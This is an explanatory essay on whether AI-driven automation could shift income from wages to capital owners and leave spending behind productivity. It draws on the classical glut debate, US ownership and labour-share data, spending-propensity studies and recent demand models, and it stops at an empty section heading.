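# Capital ownership, AI productivity gains and demand: whether spending and paid work can keep pace

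## What would it mean for demand to fall behind productivity?

Productivity is an economy's output per hour of work. It has risen many times over in the industrial countries in two centuries, and except in slumps, people have kept buying the extra output. Advanced artificial intelligence has reopened an old argument about whether demand must keep up with productivity. If machines take over most of the work people are now paid to do, wages will shrink as a share of total income and income from capital will grow. Capital is everything that produces income apart from people's work, including machines, software, data centres, buildings, land, and claims on firms such as shares. Its owners are richer than the average worker and tend to spend a smaller part of each extra dollar. The economy might then be able to produce far more than people would buy.

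### The island

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas illustrates the worry with a parable he credits to Tom Cunningham, who collects forecasts of AI-driven growth. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, and everyone lives on fish and coconuts. The workers use nets and ladders that belong to the owners and spend their whole wage on the two foods. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. Then someone invents a net that fishes by itself. The fishermen lose their work, but coconuts still need pickers, so they move to the groves. Output rises, fish costs much less, and the workers may well live better than before. Then someone invents a coconut-picking machine, and enough are built to replace every picker. The workers have no third trade to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could now produce 10,000 units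 of food a day, but the owners still want only 200 in total, so they have no reason to run the idle machines or build more.

The story raises three questions: whether the output will find buyers, whether anyone will hire people, and whether those who lived on wages will end up better or worse off. All the answers are good after the first invention and bad after the second, but small changes to the story can produce a mix. Suppose the owners develop a taste for palaces, and machines build them. Every machine is busy and all the output sells, but the workers still starve. Or suppose each of the 100 workers holds a share in the nets and harvesters, large enough to pay for 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Nobody has a job, but everybody eats, and sales rise to 2,200 units. Most of the machines still stand idle, but that hurts no one if the workers want no more than the owners do. Idle capacity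 is a sign of trouble when people want the goods but can't afford them.

Imas distinguishes output from welfare for the same reason. The economy can keep growing while displaced workers do very badly, and measured output can fall while people gain from things the national accounts leave out.

### Every sale is an income

When a shopper pays $10 for fish, the $10 becomes somebody's income, as wages for the fisherman and the shop assistant, profit for the shop, rent for the building, and pay for whoever made the net. Across a whole economy, total spending on new output equals, by definition, total income from producing it. This holds even on the ruined island, where the owners buy 200 units and the income from production is worth 200 units. The other 9,800 units the island could have made generated no income because nobody had them produced. Sales and incomes therefore rise and fall together,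 but they can settle below the level the economy could reach.

That level is potential output, which is what an economy produces when everyone who wants work at the going wage has it. In an economy with potential output of $100 a day, workers might receive $60 and owners of capital $40, a labour share of 60% and a capital share of 40%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Imas and the economist Phil Trammell, uses roughly this split for real economies. Aggregate demand is total spending on the economy's output: household consumption, investment by firms, government purchases, and exports minus imports. Suppose this economy has no government or foreign trade, and households consume $85 and save $15. All the output sells only if firms want to spend $15 on new machines and buildings. If they want to spend only $10, aggregate demand is $95 and $5 worth of goods goes unsold. Statisticians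 count the unsold goods as investment in stocks, so measured spending still equals output. But the firms didn't want those stocks, so they cut production. People and machines then stand idle for lack of spending, which is called a demand shortfall.

The size of the cut depends on the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the part of one extra dollar of income or wealth that a household spends on consumption. Imas uses illustrative MPCs out of income of 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners. With income split 60 to 40 between workers and owners, each dollar of lost income lowers consumption by 62 cents (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) and saving by 38 cents. Saving has to fall by $5 to match the $10 that firms invest, so income has to fall by about $13 (5 ÷ 0.38), and output drops from $100 to about $87.

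With the same values, demand also depends on who receives the income. If output is back at the full $100 and $10 moves from wages to capital, the labour share falls to 50%. Workers cut their consumption by $9 and owners raise theirs by $2. Consumption falls from $85 to $78, so firms would have to invest $22 instead of $15 to keep output at $100.

Cheaper borrowing might persuade firms to invest more. The natural interest rate is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) at which aggregate demand equals potential output. Say that firms want to invest $15 at a real rate of 2% and would invest $22 only at −3%. The shift in income has then pushed the natural rate from 2% to −3%. A central bank can cut rates only part of the way there, because people can hold cash, which pays zero, and will not leave much money in accounts that charge them. This limit is called the lower bound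 on interest rates. With inflation at 2%, a central bank rate of zero is a real rate of about −2%, still one percentage point above the natural rate. Firms therefore invest less than $22, and the shortfall lasts until something other than the interest rate closes it.

### The quarrel over gluts

Most of this vocabulary is from the twentieth century, but the debate began soon after the first factories. In *Of the Market for Products*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Political Economy*, the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued that a general lack of buyers cannot last. When merchants in a slow market complained that money was scarce, Say answered that a cloth merchant's customers can pay only with what they earned by selling something, so the farmer buys more cloth after a good harvest. In his words, "it is production which opens a demand for products". He added that sellers are keen to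 spend the money they receive, since it can lose value. Say accepted that there could be too much of one good, but thought that others would then be in short supply. English manufactures piled up in Brazil, for example, because Brazil produced too little to pay for them. In a footnote, he considered a miser who buries his coins, and answered that if the miser never spends them, the heir of whoever digs them up will. This part of the argument is weak, because a purchase made a generation later does not help pay this year's wages.

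In *Political Economy and the Philosophy of Government*, the Genevan historian and economist J. C. L. de Sismondi criticized Say and his English allies for treating production as the only limit on consumption, when income limits it. If output grows but the incomes of potential buyers do not, somebody takes a loss. Sismondi thought machines could benefit humanity, but that the unjust division of the profits turned them into "scourges to the poor".

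Sismondi's sharpest passage comes from an 1820 reply to J. R. McCulloch, a follower of the English economist David Ricardo. The Marxist theorist Rosa Luxemburg quotes it at length in *The Accumulation of Capital*. McCulloch had imagined 1,000 farmers and 1,000 manufacturers, each with 100 workers, who exchange their surpluses without difficulty. Sismondi asked who would consume those surpluses once machinery had multiplied them. Because wages did not rise with output, the masters, about one person in a hundred, would have to do so. If output grew a hundredfold, each master would have to consume enough to support 10,000 workers. Sismondi allowed that a rich man might consume that much in lace and ribbons, but hardly in wine and sugar. The owners in Imas's example are in the same position, since they are full after ten coconuts.

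Thomas Robert Malthus, in his *Principles of Political Economy* (first edition 1820), explained how a general glut could arise without anyone hoarding money. If landlords and capitalists give up some luxuries and servants and use the savings to employ more people in making goods, every pound they save is still spent, on wages. But the extra goods reach the market just when the rich have decided to consume less. Prices fall relative to wages, profits disappear, and employers stop expanding. Malthus was more hopeful about machinery. Cheap cotton had attracted so many new customers that Manchester and Glasgow needed more workers despite the machines. He also asked what would happen if machines could produce everything the country made at home with a third of the labour and no new foreign markets opened. He doubted that the displaced workers could then command an adequate share of the product,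 and he thought this danger was certain to materialise if people responded to cheaper goods by saving more instead of spending more. As things stood, he saw "little reason to apprehend any permanent evil".

Ricardo agreed with Say on gluts but reached the more disturbing conclusion for workers. In "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, he withdrew his earlier opinion that machines benefit every class. In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessaries that support his workers. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, and he takes £2,000 as profit and starts again with £13,000. One year he has half the workers build a machine. At the end of that year he owns a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so his capital is intact and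 his profit is unchanged. But after he takes his £2,000, he has £5,500 left to employ labour, down from £13,000. The yearly produce falls from £15,000 to £7,500, and more than half the workers are redundant.

All the output in this case is sold, and the capitalist is as well off as before but needs fewer workers. Ricardo added a case in which total output can even rise. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he would gain more by feeding horses with the food that supports fifty of them. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harms them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

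Ricardo also hedged the result. He had assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but real inventions spread gradually and are mostly funded from new savings, not from the capital that already employs people. Cheaper goods would also let owners save more, and in time those savings would hire workers again. In the interview with Patel, Imas argues that Ricardo failed to consider new jobs, and that although machines did take over the work of 1820, the share of people of prime working age who have a job is higher in 2026 than at any time except around 2000. That is a fair account of the outcome, but Ricardo did expect re-employment and even named domestic service as one place where it might come from. He could not say how long it would take or what would happen to wages in the meantime.

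John Maynard Keynes argued in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that a miser who decides not to buy dinner today has not ordered one for next week. The miser may prefer to hold money, which gives no firm a reason to hire. Spending falls, and incomes fall with it until people no longer try to save more than firms want to invest, as in the $100 economy above. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes had described a different problem, technological unemployment, which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. This can happen without any shortfall in total spending, though Keynes thought it would be temporary.

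### What each side would have to show about AI

Followers of Say have to show that the income from AI, whether or not it goes to workers, is spent without long delay on consumption or new capital, at interest rates a central bank can reach. Imas reaches a similar view. He tells Patel that AI would shrink an economy only if owners reached a hard limit on what they want to consume and also left their savings uninvested, a combination he finds improbable. Patel adds that it would be strange if machines were as capable as people and nobody wanted to build more data centres to run them.

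Those who side with Sismondi and Keynes don't have to show that the economy would shrink. They only have to show that, year after year, owners would want to save more than firms want to invest, even with interest rates at their lower bound, and that governments would not fill the gap. Output could then grow but stay well below potential. Imas accepts a mild version of this, in which weak demand holds growth towards the low end of current forecasts. Malthus's argument also has a modern counterpart in data centres. Building one adds to demand, but once it is finished the owner has to sell its services to someone with an income. Anyone who argues this way must explain why new products, or other firms' investment, would not supply the customers.

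A follower of Ricardo can accept everything Say claimed about spending, but must show that AI removes paid work faster than the spending of its profits creates it, and for long enough to matter. Ricardo took comfort from the need for people to make and run the machines, which has remained so far. Trammell points out to Patel that, counting the whole supply chain, capital receives only about half the value of American computers and electronics, and labour receives the rest. Trammell also expects that AI will eliminate the need for human work throughout the supply chains of at least some goods. If that became the rule, jobs would depend on how much owners wanted things that only a person can provide, and an optimist about employment would have to show that this demand grows about as fast as the owners' incomes.

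## Who owns the capital, and who does the spending?

On Imas's island, ten people own every machine. Ownership in the United States is wider than that, but more concentrated than the number of Americans with retirement accounts might suggest. The most detailed figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*. Each quarter, the accounts divide the total value of each kind of household asset among wealth groups, using a survey of family finances that the Fed runs every three years.

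### Who owns the shares

In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of American households held nearly $33 trillion in shares and mutual funds, or 50.9% of all those owned by households, while the bottom half held 0.6%, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). The next 9% held $24.0 trillion, or about 37% of the total, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* series. That leaves roughly 11% for the next 40%. With about 134 million households, the average holding is about $25 million in the top 1% and under $6,000 in the bottom half.

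The figure for the bottom half is uncertain. In its June release, the Federal Reserve had put it at 1.1% for the first quarter, which is also tiny. Poorer households are unlikely to have lost almost half their share of the market in three months, so the drop more likely reflects a revision.

Stock ownership has become more concentrated since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, though unevenly. The top 1% of households held 42.7% of stocks and mutual fund shares in 1989, 39.3% in 2001 after the internet bubble burst, and 52.4% in 2019, according to an earlier release of the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. The share held by households between the median and the top tenth fell the most. The Federal Reserve estimates that it rose from 17.2% in 1989 to a peak of 21.2% in 2002, then fell to 11.6% by early 2026.

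The top 1% of U.S. households hold 32.5% of household wealth and the bottom half hold 2.3%, counting houses, bank deposits, private businesses and all other assets as well as shares, and subtracting debts (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). Share ownership is a better guide to who would receive the profits from AI, because a house saves its owner rent but pays no dividend when companies replace staff with software. Shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the height of the internet boom in 2000 (Axios, *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*, 2026).

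Pensions spread ownership further. The top tenth's 88% share counts only stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts (Liverance, 2026, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*). Many Americans save through defined contribution plans, which invest each worker's account in shares and bonds. The top 1% own only about 12% of the money in those plans, the sum of two groups in the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* series. They own about 7% of defined benefit pensions, which promise a set income in retirement. But workers can't easily spend pension money before they retire, which matters for demand.

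About four in ten families had no stake in the stock market in 2022. The Fed's survey that year found that 58% owned shares, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts. In 2025, 19.0% of families owned shares directly, according to Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*.

Ownership of the companies that build AI can be even more concentrated. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Anyone with an index fund has a small indirect stake through Microsoft, but ordinary savers could not buy most of the rest. The Fed's totals for corporate equity include private companies, so the top 1%'s holdings in principle include founders' and investors' stakes, but the values of those stakes are hard to check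 until the shares trade publicly.

At the end of 2022, foreign investors held about 58% of the shares in companies listed in the UK, according to the Office for National Statistics, while individuals living in Britain held about 11%. If these companies replaced wages with profits, more than half of any extra dividends would go abroad. Some of that money would return as purchases of British goods or assets, and British savers also receive dividends from foreign companies. But even a country whose wealth is spread fairly evenly among its own people can see much of its capital income go abroad.

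### How much income goes to work

Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times reported in December 2026 that this put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929 (*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*). The 60% labour share used in the earlier examples is also reasonable, because statisticians define the share in several ways.

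In an economy with $100 of gross income, divided in roughly the American proportions, employees receive $50 and self-employed people $8. Another $16 covers depreciation, the wearing out of buildings, machines and software. The government collects $7 in taxes on production, such as sales taxes, and the last $19 is profit, interest and rent. Employee pay is 50% of the total, but this leaves out what self-employed people earn for their work. A self-employed plumber's income, for example, is partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools. If $6 of the $8 is pay for work, the labour share is 56%. Nobody can consume the $16 that replaces worn-out equipment without running down the capital stock, and the $7 goes to neither workers nor owners. Excluding both amounts, labour receives $56 of $77, or 73%.

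The best-known American measure of the labour share, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers businesses outside farming and assumes self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees. The share was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest since the series began in 1947. The investment firm PIMCO says the labour share was broadly stable from the 1940s to about 1980 and has declined since, especially after 2000, whether or not depreciation is subtracted.

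Economists disagree about how much of this decline is real. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, 2013) attributed about a third of it to the way statisticians estimate self-employed people's pay. *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?* (Benjamin Bridgman, 2018) found a smaller fall after subtracting depreciation and production taxes. Companies now own more computers and software, which wear out quickly, so they spend more of their gross income on replacements.

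The largest dispute concerns intangible capital, such as software and research. Suppose a company pays its engineers $5 to write a program for its own use. Under the old accounting rules, the $5 was an ordinary cost and the program did not count as output. Statisticians now treat the program as an investment, which adds $5 to output and $5 to the company's gross profit. If total income was $100 and pay was $50, the labour share falls from 50% to about 48%, although every worker receives the same pay. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng, in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), concluded that this change explains the whole long-run decline in the labour share. Andrew Atkeson, in *Alternative Facts Regarding the Labor Share* (2020), argued that changes in accounting methods explain much of it.

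If they are right, the long decline in the measured labour share is weak evidence that technology has already moved spending power from workers to owners, because reclassifying software as an investment moves no cash from engineers to owners. The measured share could also mislead people about AI. Companies that spend more on research and software will push it down even if they pay for that work mostly in salaries. A fall in pay relative to the profits that companies could distribute would be better evidence of a shift in spending power.

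### Who does the spending

Estimates of the top tenth of American earners' share of consumer spending range from 23% to 46%. The highest is from Moody's Analytics, an economic research company, which puts the share at 45.8% for 2025, according to a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). The popular claim that the top tenth do half the spending comes from Moody's earlier estimate of 49.2%, made before it changed its method to reflect taxes.

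Moody's estimates each income group's spending by subtracting its saving from its disposable (after-tax) income, rather than by observing what people buy. It estimates saving from data on the group's assets, so any error in the saving estimate causes an error in the spending estimate. If a group has $100 of disposable income and saves $40, but the asset data imply that it saves $20, the method puts its spending at $80 instead of $60.

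The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys households through interviews and diaries, and estimates that the top tenth accounted for 23% of spending in 2024. Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, notes that these surveys now capture less than 60% of the consumption recorded in the national accounts. Part of the gap exists because the surveys leave out things like health care that employers pay for. People also forget purchases, and the richest are the most reluctant to answer. Hoham and Yang, in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, find that the top fifth receive about 47% of reported income in the spending surveys and 60% in the Fed's survey of family finances, which makes a special effort to include the rich.

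Government statisticians have tried to fix part of this problem by scaling survey answers up to the national total for each spending category and adding items the surveys omit. Their experimental estimate of the top tenth's share of spending in 2023 is 25.7%. These adjustments correct for missing kinds of spending, but not fully for rich people missing from the surveys.

The top tenth's share of disposable income sets a rough ceiling on its share of spending. Antoine Levy, a Berkeley economist quoted in the Bloomberg column, points out that most estimates put that income share between 30% and 37%. High earners save a larger part of their income than others, so their share of spending should be lower still. That makes the Moody's figure hard to believe. The ceiling is only rough because the very rich can also sell assets or borrow against them to pay for consumption, and some report modest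 incomes. A spending share between a quarter and a third seems most plausible.

The trend is disputed as well. Mark Zandi, chief economist of Moody's Analytics, is more sure of the rise over the past three decades than of the level. Hoham and Yang, using a version of the same method that included taxes from the start, found a smaller rise for the top fifth, from 53% of consumption in the 1990s to 57% between 2020 and mid-2025, while its share of wealth rose from 61% to 71%. The government's experimental series is almost flat, with the top tenth at 26.3% in 2000.

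Even the Moody's estimate is far below the 88% of shares that the wealthiest tenth own. The two groups differ somewhat, since one is defined by income and the other by wealth, but most consumers pay for their purchases from wages, pensions or government benefits, while dividends go mainly to a much smaller group.

### What people do with an extra dollar

These shares describe average spending, but the effect of moving income from workers to owners depends on MPCs. To measure an MPC, economists look for people whose income changed by chance. Andreas Fagereng, Martin Holm and Gisle Natvik studied Norwegian lottery winners in *MPC Heterogeneity and Household Balance Sheets* (2021). Norway's tax records cover wealth as well as income, so they could work out how much of its prize each household had spent. Winners of small prizes (around $1,500) with few liquid assets, meaning savings they could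 quickly turn into cash, spent all the money within the year. Winners of large prizes ($8,300 to $150,000) with plenty of liquid assets spent slightly less than half.

Liquid assets mattered more than total wealth. A family with a valuable house and an empty bank account may spend a windfall as quickly as a poor family. In *Fiscal Policy and MPC Heterogeneity* (2014), Tullio Jappelli and Luigi Pistaferri used a survey in which Italian households said how much of an unexpected payment they would spend. The average answer was 48%, and households with little cash gave much higher figures than affluent ones. These answers were hypothetical, which makes them weaker evidence than tax records, but they show the same pattern.

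A lottery prize comes once, but a shift from wages to profits could last for decades, and people have more reason to adjust their spending to a lasting change in income. *Do the Rich Save More?* (Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, 2004) compared American households by lifetime income to remove the effect of unusually good or bad years. Households with higher lifetime incomes saved a much larger share of their income. They also saved more of each additional dollar, but this relationship was weaker. The spending gap between workers and owners may therefore be narrower than in Imas's figures of 0.9 and 0.2.

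MPCs out of wealth are much smaller. If someone's shares rise by $100, the gain might yield a few dollars a year, so even spending all of that yield would mean an annual MPC of only a few cents per dollar. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek, 2021) compares American counties whose residents owned different amounts of stock. When the national market rose, restaurants, shops and other local businesses hired more in counties where residents owned more stock, but factories selling to the whole country did not. From this difference, the paper estimates that people spend about 3.2 cents a year for each extra dollar of share wealth.

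*Stock Market Returns and Consumption* (2020), by Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Kaveh Majlesi, used Swedish records of individual portfolios to compare changes in spending among similar households whose gains differed because they had earlier chosen different shares. People in the less wealthy half spent 23 cents of each dollar of unrealised gains, while the wealthiest 30% spent about 3 cents. All wealth groups responded more strongly to dividends. *The Effect of Dividends on Consumption* (2007), by Malcolm Baker, Stefan Nagel and Jeffrey Wurgler, found a similar pattern in American brokerage accounts, where investors withdrew ordinary dividends of moderate size almost dollar for dollar but left most capital gains invested. Money withdrawn is not necessarily spent, but owners seem to treat a dividend more like income than like a rise in the share price.

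### Moving $100 from wages to dividends

Suppose a company cuts its wage bill by $100 and pays the money to its shareholders, whose holdings match the American averages for the second quarter of 2026. The MPCs in the table are assumptions. No study measures the MPC of the top 1% well, so the 0.3 used for them is a guess, slightly above Imas's 0.2. The 0.5 for the next 9% is close to the Norwegian result for winners with ample savings.

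| Wealth group | Dividends received | Assumed MPC out of income | Extra spending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top 1% | $50.90 | 0.3 | $15.30 |
| Next 9% | $37.10 | 0.5 | $18.60 |
| Next 40% | $11.40 | 0.7 | $8.00 |
| Bottom half | $0.60 | 0.9 | $0.50 |
| All | $100.00 | | $42.40 |

If the lost wages came equally from the bottom half and the next 40%, those households would cut spending by $80 ($50 × 0.9 + $50 × 0.7). Shareholders would add about $42. Total spending would therefore fall by about $38 before lower sales reduced anyone else's income.

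The result depends heavily on how much the owners spend. Each increase of 0.1 in the top 1%'s MPC reduces the fall in spending by about $5. It also matters whose wages disappear. Hoham and Yang estimate that the top fifth of earners receive 60% of all earnings. If $60 of the loss fell on them, with an MPC of 0.6, and $40 on everyone else, with an MPC of 0.8, wage earners would cut spending by $68, and total spending would fall by only $26. The losses could well fall this way if AI replaces well-paid lawyers and programmers before cleaners.

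Pensions work in the opposite direction. If $30 of the dividends went into retirement accounts that reinvested them, and the rest reached households in the proportions above, shareholders would at first spend about $30 instead of $42, and the fall would grow to about $50. Broad ownership through pensions helps workers in old age, but it does little to replace their spending in the year they lose their wages, unless they save less elsewhere in response.

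The gap is widest when the company keeps the money. If its share price then rises by $100, the 3.2-cent estimate implies about $3 of extra consumption in the first year, leaving a net fall in consumption of $77. Total spending could still hold up if the company used the cash to buy machines or build data centres.

In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, the mathematician Bayraktar (2026) combined American evidence on share ownership and the share of extra income that households spend with data on AI adoption, investment and pay. In a model of automation, this evidence placed the United States near the boundary between two scenarios. In the bad scenario, concentrated ownership, heavy losses for low-skilled workers and the rapid obsolescence of old equipment reduce both consumption and the capital stock in the long run. In the good one, larger productivity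 gains and wider ownership raise both. Bayraktar chose many of the model's values to illustrate these mechanisms, so this rough diagnosis can't settle which scenario is more likely.

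## How can automation raise what an economy can produce and lower what it sells?

In the last example, moving $100 from wages to dividends cut spending by about $38. Shops and restaurants then sell less and pay their staff less, so the staff spend less too. Yet the automation that moved the income also lets the economy produce more. In two models from 2026 that account for both effects, sales fall while capacity grows.

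Most forecasts of AI-driven growth consider only how much the economy can produce. Imas attributes their optimism to Hulten's theorem, under which the gain to the whole economy from improving an input equals that input's share of total costs. If the wages in one sector come to 10% of GDP and AI drives that cost to zero, GDP rises by about 10%. The calculation assumes that displaced workers find other jobs and that people buy the extra output, and Imas examines what happens if those assumptions fail.

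### A shrinking multiplier

Imas divides consumption into two parts. People buy a baseline amount whatever they earn this year, if necessary from savings or on credit. They also spend part of their income, and the average MPC, weighted by each group's share of income, determines how large a part. Firms produce only what people order, and Imas at first assumes that nobody invests, so output equals consumption:

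output = baseline consumption + (average MPC × output)

Solving for output gives:

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average MPC)

Imas starts from the same labour share (60%) and MPCs (0.9 for workers, 0.2 for owners) as the $100 economy described earlier, so the average MPC is 0.62. With baseline consumption of 38, output is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62), or 100. Each dollar of baseline spending supports $2.63 of output, because the people who receive it spend 62 cents of it on average, the next recipients spend 62% of that, and so on.

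Then AI takes over most work, and the labour share falls to 5%. The average MPC drops to 0.235 (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2), so a dollar of baseline spending now supports only $1.31 of output. Prices fall by 30%, which encourages people to raise their baseline consumption from 38 to 40. Output is 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52. The economy therefore sells only slightly more than half as much as before, even though it could produce far more.

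Baseline consumption would have to double, to 76.5, to keep output at 100. It rises by only 2 because Imas assumes that people become satiated. In an example he borrows from the economist Luis Garicano, the real price of artificial light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but nobody wanted 40,000 times as much light. Satiation explains only part of the slump. If people had kept their baseline spending the same in dollars, the lower prices would have let them buy 54 units instead of 38, but output would still have fallen to 71.

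Imas also calculates how far the labour share can fall before output falls too. With his MPCs, each percentage point of income that moves from workers to owners removes 0.7 units of consumption from an economy producing 100, so baseline consumption has to rise by 0.7 units to keep output at 100. If baseline consumption rises to 54, the labour share can fall to about 37% before output drops below 100. If it rises to 80, the labour share can fall to zero without output dropping below 100.

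Imas finds this reassuring because the labour share might have to fall a long way before the economy shrank, but that holds only if people respond strongly to cheaper goods. In his example, where baseline consumption rises to 40, the threshold is a labour share of 57%, so a fall of just over three percentage points would reduce output.

The assumption that nobody invests matters even more. It turns every dollar of saving into a lost sale, so even a small difference between workers' and owners' MPCs has a large effect. Suppose owners had an MPC of 0.8, only slightly below the workers' 0.9, and baseline consumption started at 14 so that output was again 100. If the labour share fell to 5% and baseline consumption rose by the same 5% as before, output would still fall by about a quarter. Such a small difference in spending habits seems unlikely to cause so large a fall, so the size of the fall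 in Imas's example deserves little weight.

Imas therefore adds investment, which starts at 15% of output. His figures imply baseline consumption of 23 in this version. With a labour share of 5% and output of 100, households would consume 46.5, so firms would have to invest 53.5 to buy the rest. He considers that unrealistic without many more profitable projects. If firms instead keep investing 15% of whatever they sell, output falls to 37. Investment then deepens the slump because it falls as sales fall.

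In his title, Imas asks whether advanced AI could shrink the economy, and he answers "Probably not." He expects the labour share to fall more slowly because people keep an advantage in work that requires physical presence, trust or a legally responsible human. He also doubts that the rich will run out of things to want, because earlier generations never imagined air conditioning, cosmetic surgery or video games. He expects governments to step in before output falls.

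In the interview with Patel, Imas accepts that fast automation could put many people out of work for a time. But he contrasts AI with the Great Depression, saying that technology was not expanding what the economy could produce then. That contrast is doubtful, since the economic historian Alexander Field argued in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) that American technology advanced unusually fast in the 1930s. If he is right, rapid technical progress and a severe demand shortfall have already happened together.

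### Fornaro and Wolf's slump

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, reach a similar result with a much smaller shock, and without assuming that investment is zero or that people's wants are limited. In their model, production consists of many tasks. Some require people, and capital can do the rest more cheaply than people can. Buyers spend the same amount on each task, so if capital does 40% of the tasks, its owners receive 40% of income. Advances in AI raise the share of tasks that capital can do.

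Capitalists, a tenth of the population, own all the capital and do no paid work. Workers spend everything they earn. Capitalists value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys, and they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Wages adjust slowly, so firms that lose sales cut jobs. The central bank keeps the real interest rate where it was before the advance in AI.

Suppose output is $100, with $60 going to workers and $40 to capitalists. The workers' $60 comes straight back to firms as spending. The other $40 worth of output sells only if capitalists' consumption and firms' investment add up to $40:

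capital share × output = capitalists' consumption + investment

With Fornaro and Wolf's values, investment is about $29.30, just enough to replace the 15% of the capital stock that wears out each year. Capitalists consume the remaining $10.70.

Now AI raises the capital share to 43%. If output stayed at $100, workers would receive $57 and spend $3 less. Capitalists would receive $43, but suppose for the moment that they still spend $40 on consumption and investment. Total spending is then $97. Firms cut production by $3, which costs workers another $1.71 in wages (57% of $3), so sales fall again. The process ends when output has fallen by about $7, to $93. Capitalists then receive 43% of $93, which is $40, the same as before.

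Fornaro and Wolf prove that capital income has to return to $40. At a fixed real interest rate, the value of the capital stock depends only on the income it earns. Capitalists base their consumption on the value of their wealth, and investment replaces a fixed proportion of the capital stock. Both therefore depend on the dollar amount of capital income, whatever share of output it represents. If that income stayed above $40, capitalists would want to save more than firms needed to invest. Some output would go unsold, and production would fall until capital income was back at $40. The capital share multiplied by output is thus the same before and after, which gives a simple rule:

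new output ÷ old output = old capital share ÷ new capital share

Capitalists and firms spend $40 regardless of the labour share, and workers spend everything they earn. When the labour share falls from 0.60 to 0.57, so does the average marginal propensity to consume (MPC). With these numbers, Imas's formula divides the $40 by one minus the MPC, so output falls by 7%, from $100 (40/0.40) to $93 (40/0.43). Workers receive a smaller share of this smaller total, and their income drops by about 12%, from $60 to $53.

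The table shows results calculated from the model's equations using Fornaro and Wolf's parameter values. The last column shows the long-run outcome if the central bank manages to keep everyone employed.

| | Before | After, with a fixed real interest rate | After, with full employment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Output | $100 | $93 | $110 |
| Workers' income | $60 | $53 | $63 |
| Capitalists' income | $40 | $40 | $47 |
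| Capital stock (before = 100) | 100 | 100 | 123 |
| Employment (before = 100) | 100 | 87 | 100 |

The same technology can leave workers 12% poorer or about 4.5% richer, depending on whether spending keeps up. Even with full employment, workers lose at first because their share of income falls before firms have built the extra machines. The 10% rise in potential output requires 23% more capital; with the old capital stock, the rise is less than 1%.

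In the slump, firms never build those machines. Firms that use capital for more tasks need about 7.5% more of it for each dollar of sales, but they also expect sales to fall by 7%, so the capital stock stays the same. Fornaro and Wolf warn that unemployment figures would understate the damage because they exclude the productive capacity that firms chose not to build.

This result depends on the real interest rate staying fixed. If the rate fell, capitalists would have less reason to save and firms would invest more. Oddly, the fall in output in the model doesn't depend on how productive the machines are. Machines that were twice as productive would raise potential output much further, but sales would still fall by 7% if the interest rate and capital share were the same. That may be too pessimistic about a technology with AI's potential. Fornaro and Wolf concede that if people expected AI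 to speed up growth for many years, investment and capitalists' consumption could rise enough to increase total demand.

They chose the 10% gain as a compromise between economists who expect AI to add about 1% to output over a decade and others who expect much more, and they call the choice "highly speculative". They argue that a slump is plausible if governments and central banks do nothing, but they don't consider it the most likely outcome.

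The result also depends on who does the saving. In *Robots Are Us*, which Imas summarises, Seth Benzell and colleagues assume that young workers' savings pay for the capital stock. As software becomes more durable, companies need fewer programmers to write new code, wages fall, and young people save less. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point, with 65% less capital. Potential output falls because people save too little, so more consumer spending would not help. With a much higher saving rate, the same improvement in software leaves people permanently better off.

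### The paradox of productivity

Fornaro and Wolf use the term "paradox of productivity" for the conflict between one firm's incentive to automate and the effect of many firms automating. A firm that replaces workers with cheaper machines can lower its price and sell more. But its former workers then buy less from other firms, and it has no reason to count those lost sales. When many firms automate, each also loses sales because the others' former workers spend less.

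Firms that don't automate lose sales. Firms that do automate can sell more units if the machines save enough money. With Fornaro and Wolf's values, capital does the newly automated tasks about 23% more cheaply than people, and the firms that switch sell about 21% more units despite the slump. They would sell fewer units than before only if the machines cut their costs by less than about 7%, which is most likely with mediocre technology that displaces people without making goods much cheaper. Every firm's revenue still falls by 7%, in line with total output, because buyers divide their spending equally among all the tasks.

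### Debts that depend on salaries

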